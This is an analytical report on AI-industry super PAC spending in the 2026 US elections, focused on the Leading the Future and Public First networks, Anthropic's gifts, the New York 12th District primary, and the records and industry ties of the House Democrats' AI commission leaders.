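In a mission statement quoted by Michigan Public, Leading the Future promises to "oppose policies that stifle innovation", policies that help China overtake the United States in AI, and "those who support that agenda". The last phrase matters for elections because it covers candidates as well as bills. But the network's two leaders rarely argue against regulation itself. One of them, Josh Vlasto, told Axios that the candidates it supports would pass "a strong and smart national regulatory framework for AI". He told CNBC that lawmakers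 should settle the regulatory structure urgently, while the technology is still young.

Vlasto's statement to Axios lists what the framework should achieve (jobs, a win over China, safety for children) but doesn't name anything an AI company would have to do. Citation Needed, a critic of the network, describes its purpose as heading off stricter regulation, mainly through a federal law that would override stronger state rules on matters like consumer protection and liability. The two descriptions are compatible, because a national law could require less of a company than New York does.

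### The Public First network

The nonprofit Public First Action is at the center of the rival network. Two former members of Congress, Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, founded it to counter Leading the Future. According to Citation Needed's *Networks*, Carson leads Jobs and Democracy PAC and Stewart leads Defending Our Values PAC, which spends in Republican races. The third committee, Public First PAC, collects money from named individuals and passes most of it on.

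The nonprofit pays for most of the ads. It supplied about three quarters of what Jobs and Democracy PAC had raised by the end of September, and an even larger share of the Republican committee's money. Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* shows that the Republican committee raised $8.41 million, about $7.9 million of it from the nonprofit. In total, the nonprofit gave the two super PACs roughly $23.3 million, or four-fifths of what they raised. Individuals who gave under their own names contributed much less. Jan Leike, who works at Anthropic, gave $100,000 to each super PAC.

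Public First Action has raised much more than it passed on. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* reports that $20 million of that arrived within ten days. Its organizers credited a backlash against super PAC attacks on candidates who favor regulation. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had given only its first $20 million at that point, which leaves at least $60 million from other donors.

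Commentators often present this network as the underdog. It raised less money than Leading the Future, but the gap in spending on candidates is smaller. By December 1, its two active super PACs had made $26.4 million in independent expenditures, compared with $37.3 million by Leading the Future's super PACs.

Carson told CNBC that AI systems have great benefits and great dangers, and that companies can't release them "with no government concern". Anthropic (2026), the network's best-known donor, gave the fullest account of the network's program when it announced its first gift in February. It listed priorities it expected the nonprofit's political allies to share, including rules that make AI companies show how they manage risks, export controls on advanced chips, and targeted regulation of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons. The priorities also included a robust federal framework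 and opposition to preemption "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards".

### What Anthropic gave

News reports contradict each other about Anthropic's role, but the company's announcements resolve most of the contradictions. Anthropic gave the nonprofit Public First Action $20 million on February 12, 2026, and announced a second $20 million gift to it on July 21. In the July announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that both gifts were for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate" at any level of government.

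The February announcement contains no such restriction. It describes a nonprofit that would educate the public and work with politicians who shared its priorities, which several newsrooms took to mean that the money would fund campaigns. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) reported that the company would spend the sum to back candidates. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) said the same in its headline. The announcement didn't say the money would back candidates, and the company's July statement contradicts these reports.

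The evidence for the restriction is Anthropic's own statement, made five months after the first gift and four weeks after the defeat of the candidate on whom the network spent the most. The restriction is at least plausible given the amounts involved, because Public First Action had $60 million or more from other donors and could have sent $23.3 million to its super PACs without using Anthropic's money.

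Still, money given for one purpose frees up money for another. If Anthropic's gift covered the nonprofit's polling, staff and issue ads, more of the money from donors who set no conditions could go to campaign ads. A restriction like this controls which dollars go to an election much more than it limits the total.

If the restriction held, Anthropic's corporate money did not pay for the $1.6 million of ads that helped Foushee, and calling them Anthropic-funded is too strong, even though the company is the nonprofit's only disclosed donor. It is safer to say that the ads came from an "Anthropic-backed network." The restriction would not have stopped the company's money from paying for the issue ad about Gottheimer, but no one has shown that the money was used for that ad.

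People who work at Anthropic did put money into elections. Dario Amodei gave $1 million to Public First PAC in May, too late to have helped Foushee in March but in time for the New York primary in June. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) notes that the PAC was free to use the money for or against candidates. According to Axios, employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave that super PAC more than $2 million. The OpenAI donors don't seem to share the politics of their company's president.

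Anthropac, the committee that Anthropic's employees fund, has given little to candidates so far. PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers* tracker lists $62,000 in donations from it to campaigns this cycle, compared with $893,000 from Google's committee.

### What each network would want from a Democratic plan

| | Leading the Future | Public First network |
|---|---|---|
| Federal preemption of state AI laws | In favor, so that companies face one set of rules | Opposed unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards |
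| State safety laws | Opposed, as a "patchwork" that holds back innovation | In favor, at least until a strong federal law exists |
| Federal standard | A single national framework, with few duties specified | Required transparency, plus targeted rules for the most dangerous uses |
| Worst outcome | Strict state laws with no federal law to override them | A weak federal law that overrides the states |

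Both networks want Congress to pass a law, and both could accept one that preempts state rules. They disagree about what states should get in exchange. A Democratic plan that combined preemption with modest disclosure requirements would be a success for Leading the Future and close to the worst outcome for Public First. Public First could accept a plan without preemption, but Leading the Future would gain nothing from it.

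Leading the Future also has a practical reason to want Democrats on its side. It wants a national law, and it can't get one by electing Republicans alone. Michigan Public points out that most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so AI legislation would almost certainly have required a bipartisan deal even if Republicans had kept Congress. Think Big's spending would therefore make sense even if the House Democrats had never set up a commission.

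Anthropic itself asks for more than is on the network's list. In July it called on governments to verify companies' safety claims, enforce safe practices with civil penalties, and be able to slow or block the release of a model that poses a serious risk of catastrophe. So a politician who agrees with a donor has not necessarily become lenient toward the industry. If the commission proposed letting the government stop a dangerous model, for example, it would be doing what one of the country's largest AI companies has asked for.

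Citation Needed notes that critics suspect Anthropic of promoting policies that would help its business. The company says its policies would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself, and that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models, which would spare its smaller competitors. But government curbs on "distillation attacks", which Anthropic also wants, would directly protect its product by stopping rivals from training cheaper models on its outputs. It's harder to see how Anthropic would benefit commercially from letting regulators block its next model, unless it expects to pass tests that its competitors would fail.

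### The New York primary

More than a third of what the two networks spent on federal candidates went into one race, the Democratic primary for the middle-Manhattan seat of retiring Representative Jerry Nadler, New York's 12th District. Alex Bores, a state assembly member, entered the race in October 2025. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law that requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards.

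Leading the Future attacked first. By February 19 it had spent $1.1 million on television ads and messages against Bores, and Jobs and Democracy PAC was spending $450,000 to support him in response, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Both sides kept increasing their spending until June. Matt Sledge, a reporter at The Intercept, put the networks' combined spending on the race at $21.3 million. PaidForPolitics, using filings through November 11, counted slightly more, with $15.0 million for Bores and $8.2 million against him. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire, separately funded a super PAC that had spent nearly $2 million to support Bores by the week of the primary.

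Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). If the ads caused Bores's loss, the $8.2 million that Leading the Future spent against him replaced one advocate of AI safety with another. The filings can't show that the ads caused it. Bores was running in a crowded field, and the side supporting him spent nearly twice as much as the side attacking him.

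This spending makes little sense for either network as an attempt to gain a vote in Congress. Molly White, who writes Citation Needed, gave Michigan Public a better explanation before the election. She said one junior member would have little effect on federal AI law, but the winning side could use the result "as sort of a threat towards other candidates". In her view, the spending was meant as a message to every other politician who might take a position on AI.

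If so, the warning doesn't seem to have worked very well. Sledge said on The Intercept's podcast *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) that candidates in the general election were competing to look like the stronger supporter of AI safety and regulation. Bores said the spending had served to "elevate the issue of AI". Other candidates may still have kept quiet without anyone noticing.

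Jobs and Democracy PAC, the committee that helped Foushee, devoted 81 percent of its independent expenditures to Bores, who held no seat in Congress and had already shown what he would do about AI by getting a law passed. It spent about $1.8 million on everything other than Bores and Foushee.

### Primaries, safe seats and contested seats

After New York, both networks became much more careful. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) compared FEC records with independent ratings of how close each race was and found that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

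By late October, the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, most of it where the outcome was in doubt, and $8.5 million on the general election. About $3 million, or 5 percent of the total, went to general election races that either side could win. That is roughly a third of the general election money, and the 5 percent figure does not mean that the rest went to safe seats.

Nearly all of the super PACs' spending in competitive races supported one candidate, Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis, reports that Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26. Graham's was the only competitive race in which it had spent money. Public First began spending on the general election only a few days before October 26 and had spent $1.1 million by that date.

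Graham lost. Counts of the network's spending on her have grown as more filings have come in. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reported nearly $4.1 million on the morning after the election, Stan reported $4.8 million a day later, and Citation Needed now puts the total at $5.2 million. Some of this money paid for ads in her primary runoff.

Later filings allow a rough update of the 5 percent figure. The two networks' total has risen to about $63.7 million. Building the Future's $2.5 million for Graham was certainly general election money, and White lists another $600,000 that the Public First network spent against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman in Colorado who lost his seat. Those two sums make up 5 percent of the total. A generous count would add the rest of the money for Graham and about $1.2 million that American Mission spent on Republicans in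 two House races, in Montana and Arizona, that were still too close to call the day after the election. That would raise the share to 11 percent, and Sledge's conclusion holds with either figure.

Leading the Future did not answer The Intercept's request for comment, so its reasons for holding back are unknown. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a watchdog group, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despise data centers and fear for their jobs. Some polling supports this. In a survey of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three quarters said that AI super PAC support would make them less likely to vote for a candidate. However, Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that wants tougher AI rules, commissioned the poll, and people don't always vote as they tell pollsters they will.

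Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million left, according to Stan. Most of the Republicans whom either network backed in close races lost. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

According to White's tracker, AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, so nearly a fifth of the money came from outside the two networks. A conservative group called Alliance for a Better Future spent some of that supporting Republican Senate candidates in Michigan, Iowa and Maine.

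Leading the Future's two main spending committees have paid most of their bills through newly created Delaware companies, $17.4 million through one and $21.3 million through another. The Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC in May that this hides the consultants and advertisers who do the work. Leading the Future has said its tactics are legal, and the FEC doesn't currently have enough commissioners to act on the complaint. The committees' filings still name the candidate each ad helped or hurt, so the dispute doesn't affect the totals above.

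### Rewarding allies or courting rule-writers

The Campaign Legal Center describes the more than $180 million donated by AI companies, executives and investors as "an open effort to elect candidates who will advance their preferred policies". That description fits Leading the Future, which states nearly the same goal in its mission statement.

That description is too broad for the whole sum. The total combines money from donors who want opposite things from Congress. It presumably includes Anthropic's $40 million, in which case more than a fifth of it came with a stated ban on election use. The total is also much larger than the amount that reached voters as campaign advertising, since the two networks' independent expenditures amount to about a third of it. The rest is still in bank accounts, went to nonprofits or other committees, or paid for things the FEC doesn't count as spending for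 or against a candidate.

The networks defend themselves in similar terms, saying they find people who already hold the right views and help them win. That would mean the money changes who sits in Congress without changing members' opinions. Jesse Hunt, a spokesperson for Leading the Future, told Axios that it was building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez of Public First said his group was supporting "strong advocates for AI regulation".

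The less flattering account is that the networks were buying goodwill from people who would write the rules whatever happened. Sledge told The Intercept's podcast that the aim in safe seats might be to "buy themselves a few friends in Congress", and added that a few can be enough to stop a bill. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) documents a more mundane motive, mainly in the crypto industry. Super PACs spread small sums across races their candidates were bound to win, which rewards loyalty and raises the super PACs' win rates. By early summer, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, but that record overstates the group's influence if most of them were likely to win anyway.

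These accounts predict different spending. Donors who want to change who sits in Congress should spend on open seats and allies at risk of losing, while those who want goodwill should prefer safe incumbents, especially those who will have power over the bill.

Public First's record mostly fits the first pattern. It spent far more on Bores than on anyone else, and he had nothing to offer except his views. Among Republicans, it supported Marsha Blackburn, who had already fought an attempt in Congress to stop states from passing AI laws. If the network had mainly wanted access to the commission, it could have used $15 million to give substantial support to the commission's five leaders. Instead, it spent $1.6 million on one of them, who was close to losing her primary, and ran an ad about another.

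Leading the Future's record is more mixed, because Think Big supported both sitting House Democrats and candidates trying to enter or return to the House. PaidForPolitics lists nine Democrats on whom the network spent at least $590,000 each in support. It spent about $4.3 million on four who were seeking seats (Jesse Jackson Jr., Melissa Bean, Ben McAdams and Dan Koh) and about $3.9 million on five sitting members (Ritchie Torres, Joseph Morelle, Rob Menendez, Jimmy Panetta and Greg Stanton). None of the nine was among the commission's leaders, and the network's super PACs spent nothing on Pallone or Lofgren, the two likely committee chairs. These omissions would be odd if the network were courting the members who would write the rules.

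Companies can also lobby committee chairs directly. According to Michigan Public, OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia spent a combined $50.9 million lobbying Congress in 2025, about as much as the two networks spent on the 2026 primaries, though not all of that lobbying concerned AI rules.

The two readings also overlap more than the networks admit. When Public First Action announced its $80 million, Carson said every dollar sent the message that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards". He was defending the project and describing support for people who agree with him. To an undecided member of Congress, his statement is also an offer of support, and Foushee's race showed how much that support could be worth. The same members could see from Leading the Future's spending against Bores that backing safeguards might bring money against them.

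Donors can therefore spend money to shape policy without trying to influence the commission. There is plenty of evidence that they want to shape policy, much of it from the donors themselves. The evidence that they were trying to influence the commission is the timing of the support for Foushee and the ad about Gottheimer, and each has a reasonable explanation that doesn't involve the commission.

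Leading the Future spent $18.8 million to support Republicans and $10.3 million to support Democrats, but Democrats will control both chambers from January. The super PAC still has $20 million and still needs a federal law, which Democratic leaders can now keep from reaching a vote. It therefore has much more reason to seek their favor than it did when it was choosing candidates for the 2026 election.

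## The members' records and industry ties before their appointment

Donors often support lawmakers who already agree with them, so the five members' earlier positions matter to Goldstein's argument. If a member opposed strict technology rules in 2021, AI super PAC ads five years later can't have caused that opposition.

The five had quite different records. Lofgren had the longest history of opposing measures that large technology companies disliked, and Gottheimer had millions of dollars invested in those companies. Lieu and Pallone had each criticized the industry and worked with it. Foushee, who later received the most AI industry money, had done the least on AI.

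### The 2021 antitrust bills

In June 2021 the House Judiciary Committee took up six bills meant to curb the power of companies such as Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. The most far-reaching, the Ending Platform Monopolies Act, could have forced them to sell businesses that created conflicts of interest with their main platforms.

Lofgren opposed the package of antitrust bills. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California's U.S. House members take a rare bipartisan stance* (2021), she joined two other California Democrats and two Republicans in a statement that the bills were nowhere near ready for the House floor. Axios' *Key House committee clears antitrust bills in middle-of-night blitz* (2021) reported that she worried the bills might ban Amazon Prime shipping, break up Apple and have unintended effects on smaller companies such as Reddit.

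In its January 2026 letter to Jeffries, the Revolving Door Project (2026), a critic of the commission, called both Lofgren and Lieu prominent opponents of key legislation to rein in the technology companies. KQED's *Do Federal Lawmakers Have the Stomach to Rein In Big Tech* gives this some support, listing both among the California Democrats who had criticized parts of the antitrust bills.

But Lieu voted for the most far-reaching bill, the Ending Platform Monopolies Act. The House Judiciary Committee's official transcript, *Markup of H.R. 3843, the Merger Filing Fee Modernization Act of 2021* (2021), shows that the committee approved it by 21 votes to 20, with Lieu in favor and Lofgren against. If Lieu had voted no, the bill would have failed in committee. The Los Angeles Times reported that the Californians who voted yes warned against reading their votes as an endorsement, so Lieu might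 not have supported the bill on the House floor, where it never got a vote. It is fair to call Lofgren an opponent, but Lieu was closer to a reluctant supporter.

### AI, privacy and finance

Lofgren took her clearest position on AI safety in 2024, when she opposed SB 1047, which California's legislature passed that year. The bill aimed to stop AI from helping people make biological weapons or cause other catastrophes. In an August 7 letter to the bill's author, Scott Wiener, Lofgren wrote that she rarely commented on state legislation but felt obliged to as the senior Democrat on the committee responsible for AI (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She later told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill had "very little public safety benefit" and asked him to veto it, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024).

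Newsom vetoed it on September 29. The Revolving Door Project summarized the episode as Lofgren siding with Google against AI safety legislation. Google opposed the bill, but so did open-source organizations such as Mozilla, which had different concerns. Eight California Democrats in Congress signed a letter asking for the veto. House Science Committee Democrats listed the signers in later correspondence. The list includes Ro Khanna, who is well to Lofgren's left on most economic questions, but not Lieu.

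Lofgren said she objected to this bill rather than to AI rules in general. In House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), she said that rules on AI risk should rest on empirical data and that the federal government should handle the issue. That position leans toward having Congress override state laws but stops short of asking for it. She had also helped write the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which she and her colleagues credit with leading to the voluntary guidelines on AI risk that NIST, a federal standards agency, now publishes. She had gone further on privacy, introducing the Online Privacy Act with Anna Eshoo in 2019 to create a new federal agency that would police how companies use personal data.

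Brad Carson, who later co-founded Public First Action, was among those who wrote to Lofgren's group after the veto. At the time, he led Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which lobbies for AI safeguards. According to MacKenzie's *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*, Carson asked the members to pass national versions of the parts of the bill they had said they liked. ARI's announcement put whistleblower protections first.

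Lieu's record on AI consists mostly of proposals for Congress to study the technology, along with some narrow prohibitions. In 2023 he introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have required human control over any decision to fire a nuclear weapon, and the National AI Commission Act, which would have set up an expert panel to recommend regulations. The second bill fits the Revolving Door Project's complaint that he warned against regulating quickly, since companies would have faced no new duties while the panel worked. Still, the bill is hard to call a favor to the industry, because the panel's job was to plan regulation.

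Other evidence against Lieu is weaker. Henry Burke, a senior researcher at the Revolving Door Project, wrote in The American Prospect in December 2025 that Lieu was so impressed by AI that he introduced legislation drafted by ChatGPT. The measure was a nonbinding resolution urging Congress to pay attention to AI so that its development would be safe and respect people's rights.

Burke criticizes Pallone for a 2022 privacy bill that would have overridden state data protection laws and, in Burke's view, replaced them with a weaker national standard. Pallone wrote the bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, with Republicans, and his committee approved it by 53 votes to 2. It would have limited the personal data companies could collect and required the largest ones to assess their algorithms for harm. Californians might have lost some protection, but most states had no general privacy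 law for it to override. In 2022 Pallone was willing to give up state authority in return for federal rules he considered strong enough, and the fight over AI four years later involved the same trade.

Gottheimer's main AI bill before he joined the commission was the Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act, which he introduced in July 2025 with the Republican French Hill. According to Shaw and Moore, it would require financial regulators to set up "AI Innovation Labs", where firms could try out AI products under looser rules and without the usual threat of enforcement. More than 60 advocacy groups objected, according to the Revolving Door Project. Burke wrote that the exemptions could extend to civil rights and consumer protection laws. Supporters of such programs generally argue that supervised trials help regulators learn about a product. The bill is the most direct attempt by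 any of the five members to relax rules on AI.

Gottheimer had been much tougher on TikTok. In March 2024 he co-introduced the bill to force its sale, and President Joe Biden signed it the next month. Gottheimer's argument was about the Chinese government's influence, so his position on TikTok is weak evidence of how he would treat an American company.

Foushee's position has to be inferred from group documents. She belongs to the New Democrat Coalition, a business-friendly caucus, and helped write its innovation agenda. Burke quotes the agenda as calling for Congress to "regulate incrementally" and to work with AI companies on next steps. Because many members wrote the agenda together, it is weak evidence of what she would do about a specific issue such as mandatory safety testing. Foushee also belongs to the Congressional Progressive Caucus, which endorsed her in 2026.

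### Gottheimer's Microsoft holdings

Gottheimer worked at Microsoft before entering Congress and has kept a large investment in the company. House rules require members to report their assets in broad ranges, so nobody can work out an exact total from the filings. Gottheimer's *Financial Disclosure Report* (2025), which covers 2024, lists these positions, all owned jointly with his wife:

| Holding | Reported value |
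|---|---|
| Microsoft stock, main account | $5,000,001–$25,000,000 |
| Microsoft stock, second account | $500,001–$1,000,000 |
| Microsoft call options, three positions | $1,000,001–$5,000,000 each |
| Apple stock, two accounts | $600,002–$1,250,000 |
| Meta stock | $250,001–$500,000 |
| Amazon stock | $100,001–$250,000 |

Gottheimer's Microsoft positions total between $8.5 million and $41 million, and the shares alone total between $5.5 million and $26 million. Heer (2025), in *Corporate Democrats Are Foolishly Surrendering the AI Fight*, wrote that Gottheimer owned more than $40 million in Microsoft stock. That could be true only if the options counted as stock and nearly every position were at the top of its range.

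A call option gives its owner the right to buy shares at a fixed price until a certain date. Gottheimer's options were to buy Microsoft shares at $230 to $240 each when the stock was trading above $400, so the options would gain or lose value much as the shares did.

Gottheimer doesn't appear to choose his trades. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Dem Who Wants To Ban Congressional Stock Trading Recently Disclosed Having Millions*, from a conservative outlet, reports that a third party acquired the options. The dates in Gottheimer's *Periodic Transaction Report* (2025) support this. It includes stock trades from mid-February that he learned about only on March 5, as one would expect if a manager at Morgan Stanley, where he keeps the accounts, made the decisions and told him afterward.

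This helps answer an accusation of insider trading but not one of a conflict of interest. Gottheimer's disclosures list his Microsoft positions by name, so he knows he would benefit if the company did well. A blind trust would keep him from knowing what it holds. The Daily Caller notes that he had pledged to put his assets in one and that he co-sponsors a bill to restrict stock trading by members of Congress.

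The size of Gottheimer's trades was drawing attention before anyone planned the commission. Sludge's *Gottheimer, Who Pushed TikTok Ban, Invests in Microsoft* (2025) found that he and his wife had bought between $3.5 million and $16 million of Microsoft options in February 2025 and sold between $2.7 million and $11.5 million. Microsoft was then in talks to buy TikTok, which had to be sold under Gottheimer's own bill. A report from the Clerk of the House (2026) shows two more purchases of Microsoft options after his appointment, both on March 25, 2026, one for at least $500,000.

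These holdings may be a more serious conflict than the campaign money. A 10 percent rise in Microsoft's share price would add at least $550,000 to the couple's wealth, not counting the options. Super PAC ads help politicians keep their jobs but don't give them money they can spend. The stock also predates the 2026 election and gave him an interest in the industry's success without any action by AI donors.

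### Support in earlier elections

Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC, backed Gottheimer before 2026. Burke calls the funding significant but gives no amount. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz helped fund Fairshake before they funded Leading the Future, so their support for Gottheimer began before the AI network existed.

Foushee's first House race, in 2022, attracted much more outside money. Dayen (2026) reports that two super PACs spent over $3 million to help her defeat Nida Allam in the Democratic primary. AIPAC's super PAC spent $2.1 million, and Protect Our Future, funded by the cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried, spent a little over $1 million. Burke puts Protect Our Future's spending at almost $1 million. The two groups accounted for 90 percent of super PAC spending in the race. Foushee won with about 47 percent of the vote to Allam's 37 percent.

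Dayen calls Protect Our Future a crypto super PAC. The group said its priority was preventing pandemics, and nothing in these accounts links its money to AI policy. The money is relevant to 2026 mainly because it shows that Foushee had relied on a technology donor before she joined Congress or had any connection to the commission. Bankman-Fried is now in prison and had no part in the later AI spending.

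Foushee's break with her other big backer, AIPAC, is more informative. After the war in Gaza turned many of her constituents against Israel's government, she renounced the group's support and co-sponsored a bill to withhold some weapons from Israel. Dayen reports that she had earlier joined a congressional trip to meet Benjamin Netanyahu. Allam credits local organizing for the change. If the $2.1 million bought any loyalty, it wasn't enough to stop Foushee from changing her position under pressure from her own voters.

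Lofgren's support from the industry grew more slowly. By 2021 she had received about $180,000 from Google and its parent company, according to the Los Angeles Times. That is roughly $15,000 for each two-year term since Google's founding. The newspaper also listed Microsoft, Oracle, Cisco and the venture capital industry's trade association among her donors. Shaw and Moore rank her second among current House Democrats in career money from the internet industry.

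### The objections to Jeffries's choices

The criticism began on the day of the announcement with Shaw and Moore's article about the leaders' ties to the industry. Burke's article and Heer's column in The Nation followed three days later. Burke argued that Jeffries wanted to make peace with the Silicon Valley billionaires who had supported Trump, and pointed to Jeffries's February 2025 trip to meet technology leaders in California.

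In their letter of January 8, 2026, the Revolving Door Project and eleven other groups asked Jeffries to add members with "pro-consumer, pro-worker policy records" and made specific charges against Lofgren, Lieu, Gottheimer and Foushee. They cited votes and donations against Lofgren, as well as investments in technology companies and family ties to the industry, linking to a 2021 New York Post article about a daughter on Google's legal team. They did not criticize Pallone individually.

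The groups also argued that Jeffries was giving up a good campaign issue. They said that regulating AI was popular with voters in both parties and that Democrats had just won elections by promising to hold AI companies responsible for the costs of data centers.

The charge of "deep ties" appears in several publications but comes largely from one set of reporting. Burke works for the group that organized the letter, and the letter cites both Burke's article and Shaw and Moore's. Most of the reporting's claims about votes and stock match official records. The main exception is its description of Lieu.

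Two of the five replied in Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division*. Lieu said the commission was focused on getting a federal standard through Congress, and asked whether companies would rather have rules "coming from 17 states" or from Congress. Foushee said the commission would work to ensure that all Americans share in AI's benefits, and pointed to her work on civil rights and antitrust. Neither addressed the request for new members. Lieu's answer may have worried the critics further, since a federal standard replacing state rules was among their fears.

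Axios did not quote a reply from Jeffries to the letter, and none has turned up elsewhere. His spokesperson also didn't immediately answer questions about the commission's first meeting, according to an article Ted Lieu's office posted the same day. Gottheimer, Lofgren and Pallone don't seem to have responded to the letter either.

The leadership didn't change. On March 5, the Congressional Labor Caucus (2026), a group of pro-union House members, addressed a letter to the same five people. On June 4, Lieu, Foushee and Gottheimer still signed as co-chairs on the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026). Six weeks later, civil rights, labor and women's groups wrote to the three as co-chairs, in a letter available from the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2026). Members the critics preferred could still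 take part, but Jeffries made none of them a co-chair.

### Did agreement come before the money?

Lofgren opposed the antitrust package in 2021 and California's AI safety bill in 2024. Gottheimer introduced his finance bill in July 2025 and said that December that House Democrats could accept preemption with carve-outs. Public First Action's ad about him followed two months later, and Leading the Future's endorsement about four months later. The 2026 support can't have caused any of these positions, although it could have encouraged Gottheimer to keep his.

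Google was giving to Lofgren long before 2021, and Fairshake had supported Gottheimer before 2026. Those donors may have influenced the two members, or may have chosen them because they were already sympathetic, and the same uncertainty applies to each earlier election. Lofgren also represents thousands of people whose jobs depend on technology companies, which would give her a reason to defend the industry even without donations.

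Leading the Future's super PACs spent nothing on Lofgren, although she had opposed a major state AI law and said that the federal government should handle the issue, which is close to what the network wants. They spent heavily on Greg Stanton of Arizona. Competition Policy International's *US Lawmakers Advance Break Up Antitrust Bill* names both members among the four Democrats who voted against the Ending Platform Monopolies Act. Agreement may have made both of them acceptable to the network, but it doesn't explain why only Stanton got the money. Lofgren's safe seat may be part of the reason.

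Foushee is an even worse fit. The caucus agenda she helped write favored slow, cooperative regulation, which seems closer to Leading the Future's position than to that of the Public First network, which spent $1.6 million to help her. The network may have known something about her views that isn't in the public record, or it may have cared more about her new post or about keeping Allam out of Congress than about her past positions.

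Events in the weeks before the ads leave all of these possibilities open. At a late January town hall on AI, local high school students asked Foushee to promise not to take money from the AI lobby. According to Dayen, the organizers cut the question and said that she and Lieu had a flight to catch, though the two were holding a fundraiser in the district the next morning. When a student caught up with her, she said, "I haven't pledged anything." By mid-February, someone Dayen couldn't identify was paying for a poll on whether voters in the district would favor a candidate who supported strong AI safeguards. Two weeks before the primary, Dayen couldn't tell from Foushee's record which side of the AI debate would want to help her. He thought AI money might still arrive for either her or Allam, even though Allam had sworn it off.

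The critics' more basic complaint was about Jeffries. If he chose people the industry already found acceptable, donors wouldn't need to change anyone's mind afterward. The records of Lofgren and Gottheimer give that theory some support, but Lofgren and Pallone were chosen because of their committee posts, and Lieu had already led the House's bipartisan AI task force. Jeffries's own record doesn't fit the theory well either. In 2021 he voted for the Ending Platform Monopolies Act and sponsored another of the six antitrust bills, one that would have made it harder for the largest platforms to buy competitors.

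## What the commission has said and done on AI policy

If donors shaped the Democrats' AI plan, their influence should show up in the commission's work, but there isn't much of that work to examine. In its first year the commission held meetings, and its three appointed co-chairs toured the San Francisco Bay Area and rejected a bipartisan draft bill that would have overridden some state AI laws. The commission does not appear to have published the plan by early December 2026.

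### Meetings, a labor letter and a trip to California

The co-chairs first met Jeffries on January 8, 2026, the same date as the critics' letter objecting to their appointments. An unnamed source confirmed the meeting to Axios' *AI+ Government*. The party had not decided whether to run on a populist message about workers, technology billionaires and data centers or to be friendlier to the industry, as Axios described the choice. An adviser to a progressive House member said many Democrats in Congress saw AI and the cost of living as winning issues. Another House Democratic staffer saw "equal political risk" in simply condemning data centers.

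Consultants and advocates told Axios that some Democrats might also fear losing more support from Silicon Valley, after much of the industry moved to the right. If so, donors had some influence over the party before any AI super PAC ran an ad for Foushee. But the claim was about Democrats in general, and no one linked the fear to the commission's leaders.

The Congressional Labor Caucus (2026) wrote to all five leaders on March 5, two days after Foushee's primary. Its four co-chairs, Debbie Dingell, Steven Horsford, Donald Norcross and Mark Pocan, asked for labor representatives on any panel the commission held and for frequent consultation with caucus members. They argued that AI can make work better only if workers are free to form unions and the law requires companies to develop and use the technology fairly. They also asked for transparency about AI use, copyright protection, limits on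 harmful uses at work and bans on uses that violate civil rights.

They were firmest about preemption, calling it "a brazen attempt to silence local voices" and saying the commission "must stake out a clear position" against it. They also urged Democrats to resist industry efforts to pass light-touch rules. The letter does not mention super PACs, although one had just spent $1.6 million to help one of the letter's recipients.

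The White House released its national AI framework later that month. The commission then held a listening session about it with three major Democratic caucuses, according to Transformer's *The two fronts in the OpenAI and Anthropic battle*, which does not name them. Meanwhile, more than two dozen House Democrats introduced a bill to repeal Trump's December executive order on state AI laws. Yvette Clarke said the framework was "written by Big Tech, for Big Tech." Within about three weeks, Clarke was on Leading the Future's list of endorsed Democrats, so the network evidently did not require its candidates to support the White House's version of preemption.

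In the spring, Lieu, Foushee and Gottheimer spent two days in the Bay Area. *AI Commission Co-Chairs Lieu, Foushee, Gottheimer Travel to California's Bay Area* (2026), from Gottheimer's office, says they met academics, scientists, students, educators, labor experts, startup founders, companies and state officials. Their stops included Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the College of San Mateo and Stanford, where they met Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who studies how AI affects work.

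The announcement does not name any of the companies, so readers can't tell whether the co-chairs visited OpenAI or Anthropic, which both have their headquarters in San Francisco. A visit would have been normal for lawmakers studying AI, but the names would have shown whether the commission was hearing from companies whose executives or employees were also paying for election ads.

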